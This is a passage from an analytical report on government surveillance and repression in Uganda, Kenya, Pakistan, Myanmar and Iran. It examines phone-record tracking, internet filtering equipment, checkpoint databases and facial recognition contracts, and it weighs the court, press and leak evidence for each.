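Soldiers can find a politician at home, or wait on the road to a planned rally, without tracking a phone. It is harder to explain how they found Tukamushaba at a hotel. She was a candidate preparing for the next day's vote, so many local people might have known where she was staying, but her phone's location could also have led soldiers there.

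Uganda has tools that could track people. Biometric Update's *Fresh concerns over impact of Uganda’s expanding digital surveillance* describes number plates that the authorities can track in real time and compulsory SIM card registration, which uses biometric data linked to the national identity card. It also mentions a television journalist whom Apple warned about spyware. The evidence from January 2026 shows soldiers and police using guns, sticks and wires, and none of these reports connects a number plate, SIM card or camera to an arrest during the election.

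Where the evidence mentions phones, soldiers searched them by hand. A candidate whom Amnesty International calls Philip said that his captors took his phone, saw that he belonged to many party WhatsApp groups, called him a terrorist and caned him until his legs went numb. Wine's wife, Barbara Kyagulanyi, said that men who raided the family home pulled her hair and sat on her while demanding that she unlock her phone, which she refused to do.

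Other evidence suggests that the state's technology was not very effective. Wine escaped from his home on 16 January and was still in hiding a week later, although his face is among the best known in Uganda. Kainerugaba admitted that most of the party's leaders were in hiding too. Cameras cannot film someone who stays indoors, so this proves little about facial recognition, but it suggests that the army had no easy way of finding people. The fingerprint and face checks for voters also failed in many places, and Museveni ordered a return to manual voting, as Janes reported. The internet shutdown would have made social media monitoring much less useful, because most people could not post.

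Some of the most useful camera footage came from private citizens. Zedriga's son said security footage showed eight soldiers taking her away in two vehicles. Someone on a balcony filmed a woman, apparently Tukamushaba, getting into a van with armed men. Wine said soldiers switched off the security cameras when they raided his compound.

### Protests and abductions in Kenya

In June 2024 young Kenyans began protesting against a bill to raise taxes on basic goods and services. They organised on TikTok and X without formal leaders, and the protests reached 44 of the country's 47 counties. On 25 June some of the crowd entered parliament, and police fired live rounds. New protests followed in June 2025. Amnesty International's *This Fear, Everyone Is Feeling It* (2025) estimates that the security forces killed at least 128 people, arrested 3,000 arbitrarily and forcibly disappeared 83 between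 June 2024 and the report's publication.

Many of the people who disappeared were alleged organisers or were well known online. Human Rights Watch found that the officers involved came mostly from the Directorate of Criminal Investigations, the main detective branch, with help from military intelligence and other units. President William Ruto partly admitted the practice in December 2024, when he promised to stop the abductions.

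A leaderless protest organised on phones is harder to repress than a political party with offices and a membership list. To abduct someone known mainly by an online account, police have to learn the person's name and then where they are on a particular day. Police can get the location from a neighbour, a photograph posted online, a street camera or a phone company.

Albert Ojwang, a 31-year-old Kenyan teacher and blogger, died in custody in June 2025 after police linked him to a post alleging that a senior officer was under investigation for corruption. Police arrested him in western Kenya, drove him 350 kilometres to Nairobi and found him unconscious in a cell early the next morning. They said he had killed himself, but the post-mortem found head injuries and compression of the neck, and ruled out suicide.

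### Cameras or phones

There is little evidence linking Kenya's street cameras to repression. Safaricom, the country's largest phone company, agreed in 2014 to build a police surveillance system for Nairobi and Mombasa, which it describes as street cameras sending live pictures to a control centre. Amnesty International says that facial recognition cameras densely cover Nairobi's central business district, where all the city's major protests take place. Police could plausibly have used them to identify protesters, but Amnesty International presents the cameras as background and does not link them to any abduction.

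Evidence about phones is much stronger. A month of call records shows where someone sleeps and works, and the latest records show roughly where their phone is now if it is switched on.

Kenyan police need a court order to obtain these records. Nation's *How Kenyan police use mobile phones to track, capture suspects*, a months-long investigation published in October 2024, found that police could easily get them without one. Police officers worked in a liaison office attached to Safaricom's headquarters. A British company, Neural Technologies, had built a system that gave security agencies almost instant access, and its former project manager described on the record how Safaricom had asked for it in 2012. An officer in a paramilitary police unit said that in the last stage of a pursuit, the phone network gives a radius, a sensor traces the phone's signal to within about 10 metres, and the team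 gets out and surrounds the area.

Neural Technologies also built a prototype that is closer to AI. Its staff called it "Find My Friends". An officer enters one person's number, and the software maps that phone's movements. It then searches for other phones that move in the same way, and the people carrying them become possible suspects.

This method will produce many false leads in a city. Suppose 20,000 phones connect to the masts around a protest, including those of shoppers and office workers, and one owner in 200 lives near the target. The software would find 100 phones that were close to the target both during the protest and at night, and most would belong to neighbours the target had never met. The company used Safaricom's database to demonstrate the prototype to reporters, but there is no evidence that police used the prototype on the protesters.

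The investigation's weakness is that its detailed cases date from 2017 and 2021, before the protests. They mostly concern suspected terrorists and foreign dissidents. Safaricom denied the findings, said it released records only when a court order required it, and withdrew all its advertising from the newspaper's parent company. The company's lawyers later told Amnesty International that its systems could not track a subscriber's live location. That might be true in a narrow sense, if police work out the location themselves from very recent records.

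### The Mokaya case

The trial of David Mokaya, a finance student, provided previously missing proof that Safaricom had given customer data to police. In November 2024 police investigated Mokaya for posting an AI-generated image of a funeral procession for Ruto. On 14 November detectives wrote to Safaricom asking for the records of four phone numbers. Daniel Khamisi of Safaricom's security department testified in 2025 that the company sent the detectives a report covering the previous month, and admitted that there had been no court order, according to News Trends' *Safaricom Admits to Releasing Student’s Data Without Court Order, Court Hears*. According to Amnesty International's account of the testimony, the phone's location was also traced.

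This contradicts Safaricom's statement, made only two weeks before the detectives' letter, that it released records only under a court order. The police needed just one letter about a rude picture to get a month of someone's phone records. Mokaya was arrested and tried, not abducted, so his case proves that police could get records this way during the months of the abductions, but not that the abductors did.

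The evidence that surveillance was used in the abductions themselves is mostly suspicion. Bernard Kavuli, who disappeared for more than two weeks, said in an affidavit that he had received strange calls shortly beforehand. His captors may have called him to make his phone produce a fresh location record. Etyang (2025) reports in *Tech-facilitated violence increased during Gen Z protests* that several people said their abductors had shown them screenshots of private calls. The screenshots could have come from a phone company, spyware or a friend's seized phone.

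In one Kenyan case, Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that investigates spyware, found a program called FlexiSpy on the phones of two filmmakers. It dated the infection to May 2025, when the filmmakers were in custody and police had their phones. Shabibi (2026) argues in *Telecoms, Ubiquitous Surveillance and State Crime* that human rights groups focus too much on spyware, which is rare, and too little on phone networks, which locate every user. The Kenyan evidence supports this argument and suggests that a debate focused on AI and facial recognition could miss phone network tracking, which is probably doing the most damage.

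### What Kenyan courts and the regulator did

In February 2026 a magistrate acquitted Mokaya. She found no direct evidence that he had committed the offence and said police had "failed miserably" by taking evidence from Safaricom without court orders, according to Nation's *Ruto false information case collapses, David Mokaya acquitted*. Mokaya then sued Safaricom, and the High Court ordered the company and the detectives not to share his data while it considers the case, according to Law and Power Kenya's *High Court restrains Safaricom from sharing David Mokaya’s data without authority*.

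Other Kenyan judges have acted quickly. In December 2024 a court refused to let prosecutors hold 14 demonstrators for two weeks and search their phones. In June 2025 the High Court reversed a ban on live protest coverage the same day the authorities imposed it. Another High Court judge ruled that the police chief would be personally liable for unlawful force against peaceful demonstrators, according to Mwananchi's *Koome tenure haunts Kanja as court sides with doctors union*.

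The data protection regulator has been much less visible. Parliament created the post of Data Protection Commissioner in 2019, and unlawful access to millions of people's phone records would seem an obvious case for it. The commissioner does not appear to have published any finding about Safaricom, and Amnesty International wrote in November 2025 that state authorities had failed to investigate the allegations.

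Courts also have trouble getting evidence about disappearances. The liaison officers who retrieve phone records for a judge are colleagues of the police whom those records might incriminate. In 2021 Trevor Ndwiga, a terrorism suspect, disappeared while on bail. Safaricom certified two sets of location records for the same phone and month, one placing him on the way to the Somali border and the other in Nairobi.

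*Safaricom Says Old Call Records Are Gone* (Diarra, 2026) reports that Safaricom told the High Court it keeps call data for only 90 days, in a case about a missing businessman, Jimmy Mutava. Yet in Ndwiga's case, it produced records from September 2021 in February 2022, about five months later. It may have changed its policy since, or somebody may have asked it to preserve those records. Quick deletion is ordinarily good for privacy, but here it gives a family only three months to get a court order before the best evidence of an abduction is deleted.

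Few officials have faced punishment. By April 2025 Kenya's police oversight authority had recorded 60 deaths from the 2024 protests, finished 22 investigations and brought two cases to court, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: Kenya*. The High Court has found that disappearances and killings in Kenya are widespread and systematic enough to meet the legal definition of crimes against humanity. It declined to refer them to the International Criminal Court because it considered that Kenya's institutions could handle them, as Radio Generation's *High Court rejects ICC referral in Kenya disappearance cases* reported.

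Some victims have started to receive compensation, though mostly not for enforced disappearances. By August 2026 a government panel had paid 896 million shillings, roughly $7 million, to 680 people, according to The Standard's *Victims of enforced disappearance shouldn't vanish into a black hole*. The national human rights commission had verified 35 disappearances, but the scheme excluded such victims, and ten people sued over the exclusion. The High Court ordered the government to set aside 105 million shillings until the court decides their case, according to Kamau (2026), in *A Genuine Concern*. That would be 3 million shillings, about $23,000, for each verified disappearance.

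### Two kinds of weak law

Uganda's and Kenya's laws look fairly similar, but the countries differ in what happens when somebody tries to use them. Both passed data protection laws in 2019. Uganda also has a 2012 law against torture and a 2019 law that makes officials personally liable for violating human rights.

| | Uganda | Kenya |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | A 2010 law gives the state broad powers to intercept messages | Police need a court order for phone records but have obtained them without one |
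| Oversight body | No judicial oversight of the cameras | An authority investigates police killings; the data regulator has been quiet about Safaricom |
| Access to courts | The High Court heard a disappearance petition, and the army denied holding the woman | Courts have excused defendants, protected data and ordered money set aside |
| Consequences for officials | None reported three months after the 2026 election | Two cases in court from 60 registered deaths by April 2025 |

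Zedriga's case shows that petitioning a court in Uganda may not reveal where a detainee is held. Her son petitioned the High Court, and on 23 January the army said that it did not have her. Her family learned where she was only on 6 February, when the authorities charged her. Either the army's answer was false or another part of the state was holding her.

Kenyan police have also denied holding people who disappeared. In a November 2026 case about a man named Abshir Abdi, a Kenyan court declared that the state cannot escape responsibility for missing people simply by denying that it has them (Gitonga, *Security chiefs to be held accountable for abductions, court declares*). After Abdi and another man reappeared, police chiefs opposed letting them tell the court what had happened.

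Victims have a real chance of winning an acquittal, a court order or compensation in Kenya's courts, but rarely in Uganda's. Kenya's courts have not stopped the abductions, however, since police were still in court over new ones more than two years after the first protests. Judges also cannot rule on a request for phone records unless someone tells them about it. Detectives did not have to tell anyone about their letter to Safaricom, which became public only because they put Mokaya on trial.

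### Did these governments need AI?

Uganda's government has jailed, beaten and shot its opponents for decades, and Kenyan police were making people disappear long before the protests of 2024, so it is reasonable to doubt that the technology makes much difference. Uganda's 2026 election supports this doubt, because the army carried out a brutal crackdown without visible help from cameras. African Arguments' *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression* largely accepts this, but argues that AI lets governments carry out existing repression with fewer resources and more selectively, so that they can go after the few people around whom others might gather.

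The evidence for that is uneven. The best-supported addition is that police can identify people after the event. They can't catch most of the crowd at a large protest, but recordings let them keep making arrests for weeks, as the Ugandan police said they did in 2020. Someone deciding whether to join a march then has to consider the risk of being arrested later as well as on the day. Iran's police have used cameras in a similar way against women who break the dress code.

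Phone records also reduce the need for informants, who have to be in place before anything happens, must be paid and may lie. Safaricom's records already covered Mokaya's calls for the month before the detectives wrote their letter. Following one student for a month would take a team of officers, and they could not do it retroactively. Informants are still better at learning what people intend, because a record shows that two phones were in contact but not what their owners were planning. None of this required AI except the prototype that looks for phones moving together. AI would mainly speed up sorting the records.

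Fear is the hardest effect of surveillance to measure. Amnesty International interviewed 31 activists aged 18 to 28, and all of them had changed how they posted online. As with the interviews in Buenos Aires, the sample is unrepresentative, and fear of surveillance is hard to separate from fear of violence. Nine of the activists had received violent threats in private messages, and everyone knew about the killings. Surveillance probably makes this fear worse because nobody can tell which precautions work. Some activists now avoid Safaricom, and others have switched to old keypad phones, which cannot run encrypted messaging apps and which phone masts can locate just as easily.

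## Pakistan and Myanmar: monitoring of phones and the internet

Pakistan and Myanmar have put monitoring equipment inside their phone and internet networks, so officials can often watch people without asking anyone. In Kenya, by contrast, detectives had to write to Safaricom to get David Mokaya's phone records, and their letter became evidence against them. Pakistan and Myanmar rank 130th and 138th of 143 countries on the rule-of-law index, and both have bought internet filtering technology from the same Chinese company. Some Pakistani judges still rule against the intelligence agencies, and newspapers report the rulings. In Myanmar, the army overthrew the elected government in February 2021 and has crushed judicial and press checks on its power.

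### The Geedge leak

*Geedge Cases* (Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, 2026) reports that 572 gibibytes of documents and code leaked from Geedge Networks and a related laboratory in September 2025. Geedge sells censorship and surveillance equipment to governments, and one of its founders, Fang Binxing, was an architect of China's national firewall. The research group InterSecLab studied the leak. According to a summary of that study by Lantern, which makes a tool for getting round censorship, the documents cover work for Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and one country that InterSecLab could not name.

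The leak is very probably genuine, because it would be extremely hard to forge code that behaves like a system already in operation. *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak* describes how computer scientists built and ran the company's main firewall from the leaked code. The software's quirks, including an unusual way of generating random numbers, let them recognise similar equipment at work in China's firewall.

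A supplier's files are better evidence of what it sold and installed than of how officials used the equipment. Nobody appears to have traced a particular arrest in either country to a Geedge machine.

### How deep packet inspection works

Data crosses the internet in small packets, each with an address and some content. Ordinary network equipment reads the address and passes the packet on. Deep packet inspection also reads the content, as far as encryption allows, in four steps:

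1. Engineers install the equipment where most traffic has to pass. Amnesty International's *Shadows of Control* (2025) cites a leaked status document from December 2023 that places Pakistan's system at an undersea cable landing station, two telephone exchanges and an international gateway in Karachi.
2. The equipment groups packets that belong to the same connection and works out whether they carry a web page, an email, a call or something else.
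3. It extracts identifying details, such as the name of the website.
4. It compares those details with a set of rules, then lets the connection through, records it, slows it down or cuts it off. Pakistan's system had 650,000 web addresses on file in December 2023.

Encryption hides much of the content but not all of the details. The operator can read whole pages on websites that use plain HTTP. On sites that use HTTPS, as most now do, the operator normally sees which site someone visited but not the page or anything they typed. The operator can also read emails that badly configured mail servers send unencrypted, and can see that somebody used WhatsApp but cannot read the messages.

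*Inside the Great Firewall Part 2* (2025), an analysis by the security company DomainTools, adds that Geedge's gateway can intercept encrypted web sessions by posing as the website and decrypting the traffic. A browser will normally warn the user unless the device has been set up to trust the impostor, so this works best on phones and computers that the authorities have already tampered with. Amnesty International also lists a function that inserts spyware into unencrypted web pages in transit. Either function would reveal far more than a list of visited sites, but the evidence does not show that Pakistan or Myanmar has used them.

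### Finding privacy tools and naming users

Many people get around these systems with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends all their traffic through an encrypted tunnel to a server abroad. The gateway can detect only the connection to that server, not the sites they visit, so a censor has to recognise the tunnel itself to block it.

The simplest way to stop people using VPNs is to block the addresses of known VPN servers. The gateway can also look for patterns in the first messages of a connection, because many VPN programs open in a distinctive way. If a server looks suspicious, the system can connect to it and check whether it replies like a VPN, a technique called active probing. For traffic disguised as something else, Geedge offers machine-learning classifiers that tell kinds of traffic apart by features that encryption doesn't hide, such as the size and timing of packets.

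Such a classifier raises many false alarms, as does a camera looking for a few wanted people in a crowd. If one connection in 100 uses a VPN, and the classifier catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, just over half of the connections it flags won't be using one. Probing the suspected servers can remove many of the false alarms, but a government willing to break ordinary connections can skip this check.

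Ordinary records are enough to link a connection to a name. The mobile operator knows which SIM card was using an internet address at a given moment, and Pakistan links SIM cards to its national identity database. Amnesty International says the firewall's operators can see who visited a website and from which phone and SIM.

| Function | Method | Machine learning? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocking a listed website | Compare its name with a list | No |
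| Recognising a common VPN | Compare its first messages with known patterns | Not needed |
| Checking a suspected VPN server | Connect to it and see how it replies | No |
| Recognising disguised traffic | Classify it by visible features | Yes |
| Naming a user | Look up the SIM registration | No |
| Tapping a phone | Enter its number | No |

Most of this monitoring therefore doesn't use AI in any useful sense. Pakistan's first firewall was supposed to search the web for "immoral" content by keyword, but Amnesty International reports that the technology wasn't good enough at the time. Software that can analyze the meaning of text would now do this much better.

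### Pakistan's firewall and phone taps

Pakistan filters the internet with the Web Monitoring System, a firewall, and taps phones with the Lawful Intercept Management System (LIMS). Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) reports a year-long investigation that used the Geedge leak, commercial trade records and court documents. The figure for blocked connections comes from a Reuters report carried by RNZ (2025).

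| | LIMS | Current firewall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | Armed forces and the ISI, the main military intelligence agency | Pakistan Telecommunication Authority (PTA), the regulator |
| Function | Gives access to a chosen phone's calls, texts, location and web use | Blocks websites and VPNs, and records visits |
| Capacity | Over 4 million people at once | 2 million connections blocked at once |
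| Main suppliers | Utimaco (Germany) and Datafusion (United Arab Emirates) | Geedge (China), with parts from Niagara Networks (United States) and Thales (France) |

The figure of 4 million is a capacity, and nobody outside the agencies knows how many people they monitor. It comes from a licence condition requiring phone companies to let the agencies tap up to 2% of their customers. The four largest companies have about 195 million subscribers, so 2% is roughly 3.9 million. No agency could employ enough people to listen to that many phones. Software that transcribes calls and flags those of interest to the agencies would make the capacity far more dangerous, though there seems to be no public evidence that Pakistan uses any.

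The evidence on suppliers is strong because the trade records and the leak are independent. Amnesty International's *Sombras de control* (2025) dates the trade in phone-tapping technology with German and Emirati companies to 2014 and the trade in censorship technology with Canadian companies to 2016. The Canadian company Sandvine supplied the first firewall. After Sandvine left in 2023, Geedge reused some of its hardware. The regulator has said it stopped using deep packet inspection services in mid-2023. That may be true of the Sandvine contract, but the leaked status document shows that the replacement was in place that December.

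There is less evidence of harm to individuals. A journalist told Amnesty International that after he published a story on corruption, officials visited people he had phoned and asked why he had called them. He now goes months without speaking to his family. Officials could easily have identified the people he phoned using LIMS, but also from an ordinary list of his calls from the phone company. Blocking is much better documented, because anyone in the country can see that a site is unavailable. Pakistan shut down the internet nationwide during the protests of May 2023 and the election of February 2024, and has regularly blocked sites such as Wikipedia, TikTok and X.

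### The audio leaks case

The public learned how LIMS works because leaked recordings of powerful people's phone calls led to two court cases. In May 2023 Najam us Saqib, the son of a former chief justice, petitioned the Islamabad High Court after a parliamentary committee summoned him over one recording. Bushra Bibi, the wife of former prime minister Imran Khan, brought a similar case that September. Judge Babar Sattar heard both cases together and asked who had recorded the calls and under what law.

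Pakistan already had a fairly strict law on interception, the Investigation for Fair Trial Act of 2013. It requires intelligence agencies and police to get a warrant from a High Court judge before they intercept communications, and limits warrants to terrorism-related offences. But a 1996 telecommunications act lets the government authorise "any person" to intercept calls for national security, and doesn't mention a judge. *The Politics of Exposure* (Qazi, 2025), a Pakistani lawyer's account of the case, explains that both acts are written to override other laws and that no court has settled which prevails.

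For months the government and its agencies denied that anyone had authorised interception or that they were able to intercept communications. The regulator admitted that phone companies had to maintain LIMS but said the system was idle. The regulator's chairman suggested that a virus had already infected 90% of phones. In March 2024 Sattar and five other judges of the court wrote to the body that oversees judges, complaining of interference by intelligence agencies. Four government bodies then asked Sattar to withdraw from the case because he had signed the letter, but he refused and fined them.

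Sattar got better answers by adding the phone companies to the case. On 25 June 2024 they explained that an operator enters a phone's number or identification code, and the system automatically sends the person's messages, call records and browsing to a monitoring centre. The companies had paid for the equipment but could not see whom the agencies were watching. The government's reports showed that no judge had ever issued a warrant under the 2013 act.

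Sattar concluded that the agencies either had done no surveillance in eleven years or had done it illegally. The first possibility is hard to believe, since two intelligence agencies reportedly told the Supreme Court in 2015 that they were tapping thousands of phones. Sattar held that the prime minister and cabinet would be individually and collectively responsible for any mass surveillance, and gave the government six weeks to report who operated the system.

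### How the orders lapsed

Sattar's orders had some effect while they lasted. On 29 May he had barred the agencies and police from surveillance without a warrant, and barred phone companies from letting anyone use their equipment for such surveillance. Islamabad police soon complained that companies had stopped sending them data and that investigations were suffering. He then let the companies resume giving police data on crimes already committed. It is unknown whether the ISI stopped using LIMS, because the companies could not tell.

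The government responded on 8 July by using the 1996 act to authorise ISI officers to intercept calls and messages, so the agency could now claim a legal basis without going to a judge. The government also appealed to the Supreme Court, which on 19 August suspended Sattar's orders and stopped him from continuing. Dawn's *SC suspends IHC order in audio leaks case* reports the judges' view that he had exceeded his authority by taking up matters on his own initiative. Their view has some merit, since the petitioners had mainly challenged a summons and an investigation, and he had extended the case to the whole interception system. But he could hardly decide whether the recordings were lawful without asking how the state intercepted calls.

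The government also argued that the orders were hampering work against terrorism, a serious problem in Pakistan. Terrorism is a good reason to allow interception, but it does little to justify interception without warrants, because Parliament had written the 2013 act for terrorism cases.

Since then the government has weakened the courts that might have revived the case:

- A constitutional amendment in late 2025 created a Federal Constitutional Court and moved many cases to it from the Supreme Court, as Malik (2026), in *SC asserts relevance after FCC creation*, reports. Its chief justice, Dawn's *FCC says earlier order in Imran's release case remains in force* shows, is Aminuddin Khan, one of the two judges who suspended Sattar's orders.
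- In February 2026 the new court stopped the Islamabad High Court from pursuing the prime minister for contempt in an unrelated case, according to Aaj News' *FCC bars contempt proceedings against PM in Dr Aafia case* (2026).
- In April 2026 the commission that appoints judges moved Sattar to Peshawar and two colleagues to other cities. Malik (2026), in *'Outspoken' trio of IHC judges transferred*, reports that the country's chief justice objected and lost. The transfers took effect on the prime minister's advice, according to Pakistan's Press Information Department's *Acting President approves transfer of Islamabad High Court judges on PM's advice* (2026).

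The transfer may not have been punishment for the interception case. Sattar had also ordered the removal of the telecom regulator's chairman in September 2025, which two other judges suspended within days, as Digital Rights Foundation's *IHC Suspends Order Removing PTA Chairman Hafeezur Rehman* (2025) reports. Lawyers challenged the ISI's new authority in at least three High Courts, but there appears to be no final ruling on those challenges or on the leaked recordings.

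The state still acts against some unlawful access to phone data. In July 2026, investigators arrested three people for selling call records and locations, according to Telecompaper's *Pakistani authorities arrest three for selling confidential mobile subscriber data*. The complaint came from the regulator that requires companies to install LIMS.

### Myanmar after the coup

Myanmar's elected parliament passed a privacy law in 2017. Two weeks after the coup, the army suspended the law's main protections, including the rules against intercepting communications or demanding phone records without legal permission. The suspension also allowed the authorities to hold people for more than 24 hours without a court's permission. Judges in Myanmar therefore had no warrant requirement to enforce, whereas Sattar could ask the agencies for their warrants in Islamabad.

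The army also inherited equipment from the government it overthrew. Human Rights Watch reported in 2021 that the authorities had begun using 335 Huawei cameras in the capital, Naypyidaw, in December 2020, and that the cameras could recognise faces and number plates. Reuters reported the following year that the army was extending such systems to other cities. Well-documented arrests through face matching are hard to find, so the cameras are mainly evidence of the army's capabilities. They also show a risk for any country whose institutions might not last, because new rulers can inherit the equipment and ignore the rules under which it was bought.

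Evidence of internet monitoring in Myanmar has improved. Justice For Myanmar's early account, *The Myanmar junta's partners in digital surveillance and censorship*, could not confirm whether Chinese technicians reported to be working on the army's system came from Geedge. Drawing on the leak, the group's *Silk Road of Surveillance* (2025) names the company and 13 telecommunications firms whose networks it says carry the system. Independent network measurements cited by Lantern fit that account, showing that access to Psiphon, a popular tool for getting round censorship, was very limited in the country from June 2024 to March 2025.

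Justice For Myanmar, which describes itself as a covert group of activists, says in *Report reveals how China's Geedge Networks and Myanmar telecoms companies are enabling* that the technology helps the army track down and kill civilians. The army certainly kills civilians, and a system that links browsing to a SIM card could help it find them. But this claim goes further than the evidence, because the leak documents only the equipment. The group also has an obvious interest in making the companies look bad, so its list of companies and installations deserves more trust than its account of the consequences.

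### The checkpoint database

In Myanmar, the Person Scrutinization and Monitoring System (PSMS) is the tool most clearly linked to arrests. Since at least 2023, officials have used it at passport offices and airports to check people against a national database that marks those wanted for arrest. They caught members of the Civil Disobedience Movement, public employees who went on strike against the coup, as they tried to leave the country. In March 2025, police began running the checks at road checkpoints, using tablets and computers.

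Police in Mandalay Region reportedly arrested 1,657 people this way between 7 March and 21 May 2025, or about 22 a day. Some later accounts misreported this as a national total or as the number of faces the software had matched. The original figure is plausible but comes from the police, who may want people to think the system works. The figure alone is also weak evidence of repression, since a wanted person may be a thief or a striking teacher. An order issued that August is stronger evidence because, according to BNI's *Junta Uses PSMS System to Track and Arrest Opponents*, it confirmed that officials used the system to arrest deserters, fugitives and activists.

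Whether PSMS uses AI is disputed. Campaign groups say it uses AI and recognises faces. Mizzima (2026) reports an opposition-side claim that it combines Huawei facial recognition with Russian software and holds data on about 50,000 targeted people. But sources told Frontier, a Myanmar magazine, that in practice officials just checked personal details against the database by hand. Frontier could not confirm who built PSMS. Officers in Mon State, in the south, verified travellers by smart card or national registration number, according to BNI's *Mon State sees tighter enforcement of PSMS surveillance system*.

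The manual version is more plausible, at least for most checkpoints, because where soldiers can make every traveller hand over an identity card, checking a number is quicker and more reliable than checking a face. Facial recognition would help mainly against people who carry someone else's card. The large gain in state power probably came from connecting the checkpoints to one list. An activist wanted in one town could often pass through the next when checkpoints used paper lists, but with a shared database they risk arrest at any checkpoint that uses it.

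### After the elections

Myanmar's army dissolved the party that had won the previous election, then held new elections in stages from December 2025 to January 2026, which the army-backed party won. In the months before the vote, officials in Mon State cited election security as the reason for stricter PSMS checks, while residents reported more arrests and extortion at checkpoints.

The screening seems to have continued after the vote. The Young Reporter (2026), a student publication in Hong Kong, reported in March that blacklists still stopped people at Yangon's airport. Travellers who are not on a blacklist may also have trouble, because officers consider which of seven categories of civilian passport they hold. *Myanmar junta forces use PSMS technology to screen visitors* (2026), an April entry on the site Internet in Myanmar, lists a Mizzima story about checks on people who came to see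 Win Myint, the president deposed in the coup. The story is weak evidence that these checks happened, because it comes from one opposition outlet and the site marks it "use with caution". Such checks would still be a natural use of the system, since they would give the junta a list of possible opponents.

### What Pakistan's courts and press changed

Court proceedings in Pakistan revealed the kind of information that Myanmar's public has had to get from leaks. Phone companies told a judge how LIMS works, and the regulator had to revise its account publicly. Pakistani newspapers covered both, and Dawn later reported Amnesty International's findings in detail, including the suppliers' names. On Myanmar, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which asks companies to answer allegations against them, lists telecom firms that did not respond to Justice For Myanmar's report. Myanmar's independent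 outlets work largely from exile or in secret, so they rely more on anonymous sources and can verify less.

The courts also protected the two people who sued. Sattar suspended the parliamentary summons against Saqib and a demand that Bibi give investigators a sample of her voice. But both came from families with excellent access to lawyers, and both knew about the recordings because someone had published them. An ordinary Pakistani whose phone the ISI taps will probably never find out, and so will be unable to challenge it.

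In practice, everyone else benefited only while the orders stood, which was less than twelve weeks. The government then gave the ISI a formal authority to intercept that it had not claimed before, so the case may have left the agency in a stronger legal position. This was the second time the courts had ruled against phone tapping without ending it. In the 1990s the Supreme Court held, by six votes to one, that the government had no legal basis for tapping the phones of judges and politicians.

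Pakistan's agencies have also been accused of arbitrary detention and enforced disappearances, so surveillance there can have consequences as severe as in Myanmar. In Pakistan, however, people can still debate the system publicly and challenge it in court, and they have forced the disclosure of some information that cannot be made secret again. An agency that once denied it could tap phones now relies on a published notification that permits it to do so.

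## Iran: facial recognition and the dress code

Iran's police use cameras, a phone app and vehicle records to enforce a law that requires women to cover their hair in public. Pakistan's intelligence agencies, by contrast, broke the law when they tapped phones without the required warrants.

The police came to rely on remote enforcement after Mahsa Amini, a 22-year-old Kurdish woman, died in custody in September 2022. The morality police, who enforce the dress code, had arrested her over her headscarf. Her death set off nationwide protests under the slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom", and hundreds of people died in the crackdown. Any street arrest could then start another protest. A senior member of parliament argued that police should use facial recognition to identify offenders and penalise them without confronting them.

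### The FindFace contracts

In the summer of 2022, Iranian officials announced that they would use facial recognition to monitor women's dress, but outsiders could not tell what software they had. In March 2026, *Eyes of Iran* (Abdelilah and Métézeau, 2026) answered much of that question. The software is FindFace, made by the Russian company NtechLab, which the European Union sanctioned in 2023. Abdelilah and Métézeau work for Forbidden Stories, a journalists' network that obtained contracts, videos and internal documents leaked from Russian and Iranian companies.

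In August 2019 NtechLab licensed an Iranian start-up, Rasad Intelligent Technologies, to install FindFace for customers. Another Iranian company, Kama, later took over the business. Its head belongs to the Revolutionary Guards, the military force that answers directly to the supreme leader.

| Buyer | Date | Price | What the buyer got |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BPO, an electronics supplier | November 2020 | 4 billion rials (about €80,000) | Face searches of recorded images and video |
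| BPO and Samaneh Gostar Amin | 2021 | Nearly 9 billion rials (about €180,000) | Live identification on 200 cameras, with a database of 300 million sightings |
| City of Mashhad | Unknown | 3 billion rials (about €65,000) | Facial recognition software |
| Sharif University of Technology, Tehran | 2020 | Unknown | Two contracts for "surveillance" |

According to Abdelilah and Métézeau, the government uses BPO as a front for secret purchases. Samaneh Gostar Amin had business links to a company that provided computer services to the Revolutionary Guards and the intelligence ministry. An internal Kama document confirms that security agencies used FindFace. None of the organisations involved answered the journalists' questions.

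The live system cost only about €900 per camera, while Uganda paid at least $126 million for a network that included the cameras. A government that already has cameras can add face searches for very little money, and without a large public contract that might attract attention.

### Sales claims and evidence

All the performance figures come from the sellers. NtechLab claims in a promotional document that its software can find a face among 500 million in less than a second, with "98% probability". In the 2020 contract, the seller promises to search 100 million faces in recorded material in under three seconds. Those speeds are plausible, because comparing two templates takes very little computation. The 98% figure means little without a test of how often the software picks the wrong person, and nobody appears to have published one for the Iranian installations. Even at one false match in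 ten million comparisons, a search of 100 million faces would return about ten wrong people.

A 2021 sales video is somewhat better evidence. It shows FindFace running on a camera above the turnstiles of a busy Tehran metro station. The software circles each face and lists the person's estimated age, sex and emotion, and whether they have glasses, a mask or a beard. The video shows that the software can detect faces in a real crowd, but not that it can identify people correctly. In December 2023 a journalist posted a photograph of similar screens in the Mashhad metro and asked the city what they were for.

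The function most useful against an opposition movement is "interaction tracking". Given one person's face, it lists dozens of people connected to that person. It presumably searches stored sightings for other faces that keep appearing nearby, much as the Kenyan prototype did with phones. If so, two strangers who catch the same train every morning would look like associates.

How far back police can look depends on how many sightings the system can store. If each of the 200 cameras recorded 20,000 faces a day, the database, which can hold 300 million sightings, would fill up in 75 days. Police could then review two and a half months of anyone's recorded trips past the cameras, including trips made before that person was a suspect.

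Three months before the leak, Holistic Resilience's *Policymaking and Institutional Mapping of “Surveillance and Interception” on Citizens* (2025) had called Iran's claims about facial recognition exaggerated. The research group found limited pilots in places such as metro stations and shopping centres, no national network, and no sign that the state had mastered the technology. The leak weakens the last finding, since security agencies had bought an established foreign product years earlier. The other findings may still be right, because a licence for 200 cameras is small compared with the 15,000 extra cameras that Tehran's traffic control company planned to install by March 2026, although there may be other contracts that did not leak.

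### From a bare head to an impounded car

Most of what is known about dress-code enforcement concerns cars. The UN report *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025) describes the process in detail. Iran has never let the mission's investigators into the country, but they obtained a copy of Nazer, the police app for reporting women who break the dress code.

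| Step | How it happens | Does it use AI? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing uncovered hair | An app user or police officer sees a woman in a car, or a camera or drone films her | Officials say so, but there is little independent evidence |
| Recording the number plate | The app user types it in, or a camera reads it | Only if a camera reads it |
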